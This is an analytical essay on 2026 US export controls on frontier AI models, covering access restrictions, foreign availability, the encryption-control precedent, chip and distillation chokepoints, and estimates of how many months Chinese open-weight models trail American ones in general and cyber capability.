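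Release to vetted users first is meant to serve premise 3. The developer gives the model to organisations that defend important systems, and everyone else waits. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's second letter took this approach for Mythos 5, after an evaluation of the diversion risks. Vetted users needn't be American. Anthropic had already announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. This design depends less than the other two on recognising hostile users, since the developer only has to identify a limited number of trusted ones. Its drawback is that smaller organisations without the right contacts wait longest, though attackers may target them too.

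Anthropic's support for some access restrictions doesn't commit it to supporting all of them. *2028* calls for the US to "restrict model access" to stop Chinese distillation, but it also calls for the government to promote American AI abroad so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems. A ban on all foreigners works against that second aim, so Anthropic could consistently bar Chinese-owned companies and object when Commerce barred every foreigner, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

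Two days before the June order, Amodei also called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Such a system would restrict models based on what they can do, regardless of their users' nationality. Anthropic's principles do suit its business, since they keep the large allied market open and hinder Chinese competitors, but restricting models by capability is still different from restricting them by nationality.

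### Why a lead of months might still matter

Supporters of restrictions don't claim that substitutes are far away. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months", and Sacks's figure of six to nine months is close to CAISI's estimates. In May, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by signs that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models closed, but a month later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2.

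Supporters reply, first, that the lead could grow. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's shortage of computing power alone would put its models about 13 months behind, roughly twice the gap it reports for late 2026. On this view, weak enforcement keeps today's lag shorter than restrictions could make it.

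Supporters of restrictions also expect each month of lead to matter more as progress speeds up. Anthropic argues that a government can deploy a new military capability within weeks, and that AI companies increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. A six-month lead could then mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now, and give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for the technology.

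This argument is strong for competition between states, where having the better model on a given day matters most, but weaker for defenders. Suppose a closed model becomes able to exploit a certain kind of flaw in January and an open-weight model becomes able to do so in July. Defenders have six months to fix those flaws, however fast the frontier moves in the meantime. Faster progress would make July's closed model more capable, but it wouldn't give a hospital or a water company any more time to install patches.

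## The case for open access, and the case for controlling chips and copying instead

Many opponents of access restrictions accept that the newest closed models could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, are two of them. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed, and that using export controls could be justifiable. They still oppose the controls because they think denying access can't preserve a lead and damages American AI companies.

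### The case against denial

As their main evidence, they write that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening chip controls. They suspect the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper, more self-sufficient systems and then give them away.

But a narrowing gap doesn't show how wide the gap would have been without the controls. 80,000 Hours points out that Chinese models are still about six months behind while the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, and argues that China couldn't have kept up without American help. A July 2026 essay in Lawfare also credits American chips with helping Chinese developers catch up. If so, the chip controls leaked, which is a different problem from denial backfiring. One of Graylin and Rosenwasser's examples also weakens their explanation. When Washington approved limited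 sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it because it wanted to create demand for domestic chips, even though the ones available were worse. So Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency even when the US was willing to sell.

Their argument about customers is stronger. Businesses build hosted models into their own products, so a sudden shutdown shows foreign companies and governments that relying on American AI is risky. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser believe none of this was coincidence. The order may have sent customers to Chinese models, and Z.ai could have rewritten its advertising in response. But the company couldn't have trained GLM-5.2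 in a day, so the model would have existed anyway.

Supporters of restriction can reply that a ban on Chinese-owned companies would not affect most foreign customers. That is a good reply if customers believe the next order will be narrower than the last one. Graylin and Rosenwasser's proposal to keep American models open to the world has a similar weakness, because a later administration could still cut off access to a hosted model. An essay in Just Security makes a case for American open-weight models that avoids this problem. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and those models will be Chinese if the US shuts down its own open-weight development.

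Graylin and Rosenwasser give only weak evidence that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models. They cite a count by MacroPolo, a think tank, that more than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers working in the US trained abroad, and add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. But those figures include citizens and permanent residents, whom an export ban wouldn't cover, and they don't show how many engineers it would exclude.

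A government can also exempt employees. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rules because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick's second letter did something similar for Mythos 5. So this premise is a good objection to the June order as Commerce first wrote it, but not to access restrictions in general. But an exemption might not reassure a researcher who is still deciding where to work. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number are staying there.

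Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that denying access to US models can't affect the industries where China leads. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and is ahead in batteries, power generation and industrial robots. They think countries will succeed by spreading AI widely and safely through their industries, whichever laboratory has the best model. This is a reasonable view of economic competition, but it has little bearing on whether attackers get a particular hacking ability six months earlier or later.

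They would rely on domestic regulation to address that danger. China has required a security assessment before any public-facing generative AI service launches, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, so a fast-moving industry can evidently operate under pre-release review. Such a review could hold a dangerous model back from everyone until its developer fixed it, but it wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from using a model that passed.

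### Foreign availability in export law

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* questions whether restricting one supplier controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. This is the problem of foreign availability, and export officials have no simple solution to it. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration calls the policy problems "intractable".

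The Export Control Reform Act makes foreign availability part of the decision to control an emerging technology. In June Commerce relied on section 4817(b)(1), as Mayer Brown reported, which applies to technologies that officials have identified under section 4817(a). When they identify one, officials have to take three things into account:

- the technology's development in foreign countries
- the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States
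- how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread abroad

Several departments must take part, and the process must include a public comment period. The Act's statement of policy adds that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective.

The Act lets Commerce impose interim controls by letter once officials have identified a technology. But National Law Review notes that nothing about the June episode appeared in the Federal Register. Other departments also hadn't reviewed the order. Commerce could answer that it asked for comments on AI as a broad category of emerging technology in November 2018, but nobody could have commented then on the foreign substitutes for a model that Anthropic released in 2026.

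The Act also directs the State Department to propose each identified technology to the international export control regimes, because a buyer can get around a control that only one country applies. Even shared controls can fail. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the US and its partners tried to keep military technology from the Warsaw Pact. The Soviets used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made their submarines harder for NATO to track. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers it open to interpretation how far multilateral export control standards apply to AI models. China is the main foreign supplier of comparable models, and an agreement among American allies wouldn't remove those models from the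 market.

Part 768 of the EAR sets out how an exporter can argue that a national security control no longer works. The exporter has to show that a foreign item is of similar quality, that the country the control targets can obtain it, and that enough of it exists to make the control ineffective. BIS judges quality by comparing the two items' function, technological approach and performance, along with anything else relevant to the control's purpose. If BIS agrees, it can drop the control, but the President can keep it for a time while the US tries to persuade the supplying countries to restrict their own exports.

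A developer making this case for a model like Fable 5 could easily prove that foreigners can obtain a substitute, since anyone can download one. It could prove sufficient quantity almost as easily, because copying a file costs next to nothing, though running the model still takes servers. The dispute would be about quality, and the result would depend on which ability BIS wanted to deny. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's Kimi models are a good substitute for Fable 5 at the tasks in Amazon's report, but the government tests on Chrome suggest that they are a poor substitute for writing advanced browser exploits.

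Part 768 probably couldn't have helped Anthropic in June. The letter was based partly on a control over military-intelligence uses, and an assessment would have taken much longer than the order lasted. The procedure also suits a stable market better than one where a foreign equivalent may arrive within months, so a control on a model should have an expiry date.

Beijing could also make the substitutes less available. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, most of them related to parts of the AI industry, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Companies had to start registering these exports immediately, before the comment period ended. Chinese officials have the same problem as Commerce, because it isn't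 obvious what counts as exporting a model. If they stopped companies from publishing their best weights, the foreign-availability objection would weaken for future models but not for those already downloaded.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

People who raise this objection most often cite US controls on encryption as a precedent. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the software security company Corgea, argues that those controls collapsed and that strong encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

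In the early 1990s the US treated strong encryption software as a munition, and American companies could generally export only weakened versions. Netscape made one version of its browser for Americans, with 128-bit keys, and another for foreigners, with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, so the American version had 2^88 times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher found one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days, using idle time on roughly 120 computers.

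Foreign companies could sell strong encryption. American industry groups and academics counted foreign products to show that US export controls were costing sales without denying anyone encryption. A June 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, found 805 products from 35 countries outside the US, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The count doesn't show how good the products were, but a buyer needed only one good product to get strong encryption.

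Foreign availability failed as a legal argument against encryption controls. President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction in late 1996. In his executive order, he declared that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and that the foreign availability rules would not apply to them. The precedent is therefore little help to an AI developer trying to win under part 768.

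The controls ended through a change of policy on 14 January 2000, when the Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to non-government customers in nearly every country after a one-time technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. The surveys were one of several pressures for the change. Bills in Congress would have loosened the controls, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel had ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion.

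AI differs from encryption in the resources needed to make the product. Academic journals had published the mathematics of strong encryption, and a few good programmers could turn it into a product on ordinary computers. The US couldn't have stopped a German company from writing encryption software by denying it chips. Training a frontier model requires chips that few companies in the world can make, which gives the US some influence over the foreign supply of models.

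Foreign encryption was also a complete substitute for American encryption, because a stronger cipher makes little practical difference if nobody can read the message anyway. A model that is six months behind, however, may be unable to do what a control is meant to prevent. Chinese developers may also well need the output of American models to build their own, if Anthropic is right about distillation, whereas foreign programmers could write encryption software without the output of American products.

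The precedent fits a finished model much better. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the export rules didn't restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. Published weights are even easier to move. This suggests the US should stop trying to control the weights and look instead at what people need to make or use them.

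### Controls at the chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, a newsletter that summarises Lawfare articles, gives two of his examples: the supply of computing power, and services that help users customise models. Khawam expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the US does. He wants officials to learn what their tools can do before another crisis forces them to improvise.

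He sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves. The legal ones are that the EAR generally don't cover software or information that someone has published for anyone to obtain, and that weights may count as speech under the First Amendment. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarises Ben Vagle's warning that using export controls against open-weight models could turn out badly whether the government won or lost in court. A defeat could leave it unable to regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, while a victory would let it restrict models with few checks. The practical obstacle is that copies are already abroad.

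Computing power matters most for training, and it also matters for serving a model to millions of people, but a small group of hackers needs far less. With a downloaded model and a modest number of rented or second-hand servers, an attacker could probably match the pace of the GTG-1002 campaign. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to delaying new Chinese models than to preventing misuse of those already released. Controls on rented computing power, like those in the November rule, could at least make it harder for a Chinese developer to train abroad on chips it can't import.

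Export controls can also target technical help, though this is less familiar. Commerce can't control Moonshot's weights, but it can regulate an American company whose engineers fine-tune Kimi K3 for a foreign intelligence service. BIS already uses its power over US persons to restrict American support for military-intelligence users in some countries. That power is a much firmer legal basis than the claim that chatting with a model counts as exporting it. National Law Review also warns that the way a company works with a Chinese model can create a risk of export violations.

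But the intelligence service could hire engineers from another country, so foreign availability is a problem for services too. In the chip industry, for example, Dog Shirt Daily reports Ethan Chiu's concern that American controls still let Dutch and Japanese technicians, and some Americans, service chipmaking machines in China. A rule on customising models would have the same gap unless allies adopted it too. Open-weight developers also want customers to be able to adapt their models easily without outside help.

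Copying from closed models is another of these chokepoints because distillation needs continuing access to an American service. Controlling copying still means restricting access, but developers could restrict only suspected copiers, and the paralegal in Toronto could keep using Fable 5. The government can also punish copying afterwards. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American frontier models. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled American items to the foreign organisations on that list, but other foreign customers would keep their access.

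The table applies this approach to the things a foreign user or developer may need once a model's weights are public.

| What they need | Can US controls reach it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New chips to train a successor | Yes, while the US and its allies dominate supply | Beijing is steering its companies towards Chinese chips |
| Rented computing power | Yes, where the data centre uses American chips | The exporter has to find out who the real customer is |
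| American help with customising a model | Yes | Engineers elsewhere can do the work |
| Outputs of closed models for distillation | Partly | Copiers can hide behind other people's accounts |
| The public weights | No | Copies exist outside US jurisdiction |
| Fine-tuning or running the model on hardware they own | No | They need nobody's permission or help |

*You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the debate risks overstating the long-term importance of computing controls. It recommends paying more attention to the places where people use AI, such as cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring. This is good advice for closed models, whose developers can see every request. It helps much less with a downloaded model, because the person running it needs no account and can turn off any monitoring.

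A chokepoint also works only if the government is willing to use it. Lawfare's July essay describes the Trump administration as far more open than Biden's to selling leading AI chips to China, and attributes its unstable export policy to the rising cost of protecting the American lead. In June 2026 the US was prepared to sell some advanced chips to China while it cut off Canadians' access to a chatbot, priorities that look almost backwards on Khawam's analysis.

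### The facts in dispute

People who agree entirely about the law could still take any of the three positions, because each position depends on different answers to the same factual questions.

1. **How far behind are Chinese open-weight models in general ability, and is the gap growing?** Supporters of access restrictions see a lead of months that better enforcement could lengthen. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the leading Chinese models "at or near the frontier" already. The chokepoint approach can tolerate a short lag today as long as controls can delay later models.
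2. **Is the lag the same for cyberattacks and other dangerous abilities?** If Chinese models are much further behind at these, general scores understate what a restriction protects. If they aren't, foreigners can soon download whatever the US withholds.
3. **How much do Chinese developers gain from American models, and can anyone keep them out?** Controls on copying need the gain to be large and the enforcement to work. The case against denial is stronger if either condition fails.
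4. **Do chip controls slow Chinese developers more than they spur China to replace American chips?** Khawam's approach depends heavily on a yes, and Graylin and Rosenwasser think the answer is no. Beijing's own decision about whether companies may keep publishing weights could matter as much as anything Washington does.
5. **What can defenders get done in a few months?** A short delay is worth a lot if software makers find the serious flaws and their customers install the fixes in that time, and little if they don't.
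6. **How many foreign customers leave American models after a shutdown, and do they come back?** Supporters of the June order treated it as reversible. If customers rebuild their products on Chinese models and stay there, Commerce can restore their access without restoring the business.

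## How far Chinese open-weight models trail in general capability

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly released American models, according to one widely used index. CAISI had estimated that earlier Chinese models were eight months behind in May and six months behind in July. Chinese developers may have caught up a little since then, but much of the difference between these estimates comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

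### Turning scores into a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then counts the days between the closed model's release and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. He includes only closed models that the public could use.

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a measure of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It trailed the first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, by 64 days. Nobody had published a better open-weight model by 3 December, 29 days later, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

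The lag therefore rises and falls in a cycle. Suppose developers publish a new open-weight flagship every 100 days, and each one is 64 days behind when it comes out. The lag climbs from 64 to 164 days, drops back to 64 at the next release, and averages 114 days. Raschka's release-day figures are the low points of this cycle, so they show how soon a substitute can arrive but understate how far behind the best available substitute is on a typical day.

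Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model released on 1 December, scored 323, 14 points less than K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5, a closed model, reached 323 on 9 June. If K3.1 Pro had also scored 323, its lag on 4 November would have been 148 days instead of 64.

The score itself is an estimate. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the Progress Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI (2026) used a similar method to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating models as the students and test tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

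1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. So on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

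### The main estimates

DeepSeek published V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI used nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave the five subjects equal weight. It had committed to the tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

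Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated a shorter lag that same month. By its estimate, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better.

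Epoch's test of significance favors open-weight models. Epoch repeatedly resampled the test results, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

This choice matters a lot for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Epoch scored it at 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. On the central scores, K2.6 was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI three days after K2.6. The scores of different models partly share the same errors, so Epoch's sample-by-sample comparison is more precise than those ranges suggest.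 Even so, a difference of a few weeks between two estimates is not meaningful.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, a lag of 187 days, or about six months. National Law Review also gave the lag as about six months but wrongly named Opus 4.6 as the matching model. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 only on hacking. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 131 days before GLM-5.2, which would make the lag about four months.

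*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), estimates a much shorter lag for GLM-5.2. It applies roughly Raschka's method to the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's better-known ranking. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier.

In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla based the estimate on data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's.

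| Source | Date | Open-weight models measured | Basis | Lag | Uncertainty or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests, two of them non-public | About 8 months | Scores have error margins, but the lag has none |
| Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Best from any country, January to May | Daily average on the Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 8 points | 7 to 11 points (90% interval); 6 months on central scores |
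| yaroslavvb | 17 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months | One index, measured at release |
| CAISI | 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own runs of public and non-public tests | About 6 months | Based on the closest match, GPT-5.2 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 15 September 2026 | Best open models | Fit to METR's task lengths | About 4.4 months | Mozilla campaigns for open models |
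| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Small score changes can move it by months |

Two longer figures from the autumn don't belong in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had found a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that this result, from 16 October, comes from an index of hacking ability. The same article suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but that is a guess about the effects of tighter controls.

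### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests is probably the largest cause of disagreement. Within a few weeks of its release, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index but about six months behind on CAISI's tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 by 34.3% to 30.7% on a test of fine-tuning other language models. It also came second to Fable 5, and ahead of GPT-5.5, in a web development ranking based on people's votes.

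Rankings on one kind of work can produce dramatic headlines. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. Moonshot, K3's developer, conceded that the model's overall performance still trailed both, and Raschka later put it 95 days behind.

Chinese models also seem to do better on tests whose questions are public. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include two software engineering tests. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test of fixing reported problems in well-known programs. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with those of two American models.

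| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (non-public) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than six points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. On PortBench, it was significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

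One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. Clark (2026) suspected this of Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*, because its strong scores came with some brittleness. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but Epoch also thinks open-weight developers may tune more aggressively to public tests, and warns that its estimates of the lag may therefore be too short. PortBench alone can't prove that developers do this, because rewriting a whole program is a different skill from fixing one fault.

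*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, made a broader comparison of the lag on public and private tests and also found that public tests understated it, by almost a factor of two. If that ratio applied to K3.1 Pro, its 93-day lag would grow to about six months. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from other models and tests.

Private tests can also be unfair to open-weight models. Researchers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions, as the LessWrong post points out. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's longer estimates of the lag, because CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. It also gave GLM-5.2 the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower.

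CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. The difference mattered little in 2026, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but it matters for earlier years, when Meta's American Llama models were among the leaders. Even without Chinese models, foreigners could still have downloaded Amazon Ergo in December, an American model about six months behind the frontier.

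The choice of release date for the Chinese model matters less. Counting Raschka's 95 days back from 27 July, the deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If he had counted from K3's launch as a hosted service 11 days earlier, the lag would have been 84 days. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai also offered GLM-5.3 through its own service first and promised the weights within two weeks.

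Unreleased closed models could make a larger difference. Epoch leaves out models with too few public test results, and notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic's partners, for example, had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, counting it would add about two months to the lag of any model matched with Fable 5, such as Amazon Ergo. Ordinary foreign customers couldn't have used Mythos Preview, so the best released models are the right comparison for what a restriction takes away from most people. Unreleased models are more relevant to how long a developer and its partners have had a capability to themselves.

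About six months is probably the best single estimate of the lag in 2026 for a customer who loses a closed model and has to do unfamiliar work with an open-weight one. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and Epoch's stricter calculation both support this estimate, though they use different tests and methods. The lag can be as short as two or three months just after a strong Chinese release, particularly on popular kinds of coding, but it can be longer on particular skills. In September, for example, open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

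### Gaps in points and gaps in months

The gap in points is the difference between an open-weight model's score and that of today's best closed model. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading closed model on the Progress Index was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, so K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind. Its lag was 93 days, because Fable 5.1 had first reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September. If Fable 5.2 had scored 450, the gap would have been 113 points, but the lag would still have been 93 days. In a month without new models, the lag grows by a month while the gap in points stays the same.

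The time needed to gain a point on the Progress Index also varies. Closed models first reached 323 in June and took 84 days to gain 14 points, reaching 337. They gained the next 31 points, reaching 368, in at most 93 days. When closed models speed up like this, an open-weight developer can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in points.

Epoch reports an average gap of eight points, which also seems too large for its headline lag of four months. Eight points is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The best closed score in Epoch's data rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, eight points would take around seven months. The generous rule for ties explains much of the difference between seven months and four, which is another reason to prefer Epoch's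 stricter figure of six months.

Gaps in points are also hard to compare over time because the scales change. Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, which charts the race between AI developers. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and refits all other scores as it adds models and tests. In October 2025, Epoch reported that open-weight models were about seven points behind, which it compared to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 data, those two models were only 2.7 points apart. The rise from seven points to eight therefore doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind.

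The gap on the Intelligence Index changed even more. Mozilla's September report put the best open model three points behind the closed leader. In November, Tom's Hardware reported an 18-point gap, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and K3.1 Pro at 47. Some of this increase came from stronger American models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. GLM-5.3 had scored 60 in August, so the leading Chinese model's 47 in November can't be on the same scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version 5 that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Globaia, Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for this version, so version 5 can't show a long trend.

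Even a stable scale wouldn't show how much more useful one model is than another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that doubling a test score doesn't mean doubling the underlying ability, and that scores bunch together near 100%. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, which are too close to the maximum to show much about how the models would compare on harder problems. Months have a constant length, so they are the better unit for estimating when a substitute will arrive, although a customer can't use them to judge how much worse the substitute is.

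### The trend since 2024

Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag seems to be shrinking across the three Chinese models, but three is a small sample, and a different index can give a very different history. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. On WeirdML, Llama 405B only matched GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old, whereas the Progress Index put Llama just 71 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, released four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, didn't fully match it on WeirdML.

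CAISI's estimates also fell, from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but those models came from different developers less than two months apart. Earlier evidence gives some support for a longer lag. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was worse at multi-step hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released more than five months earlier. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed too.

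Epoch's average estimate of the gap moved the other way, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months for early 2026. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers almost three years, the second covers only five months, and the individual scores are quite uncertain.

Overall, the evidence supports a lag of some months since 2024, with no clear trend in either direction. Open-weight developers have still progressed rapidly, since they had to improve about as fast as the frontier to avoid falling further behind. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, complains that people keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations consistently put its models months behind. Qian is right that a strong release doesn't show that the lag is about to disappear. But a steady lag of about six months is also little evidence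 that American developers are pulling away.

The next Chinese flagship model will be a better test of the trend than another revision of the indices. Unless someone releases an open-weight model better than K3.1 Pro by early March 2027, the lag on the Progress Index will exceed six months, even if American developers release nothing new.

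## How far they trail in cyberattack capability

Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because they can find and exploit software flaws. How much capability such an order withholds therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail at these tasks, which could differ from the general lag of about six months. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the order to a model's ability to find flaws on its own. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview did this, finding critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

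Models with similar general scores can differ widely in cyberattack capability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. A lag measured on one kind of hacking also may not hold for another. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 easily on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CTF-Archive, a collection of difficult hacking puzzles.

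### The British estimate of four to seven months

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 4 June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. The report came out eight days before Commerce's order, so officials in Washington could have known roughly how soon a substitute would arrive.

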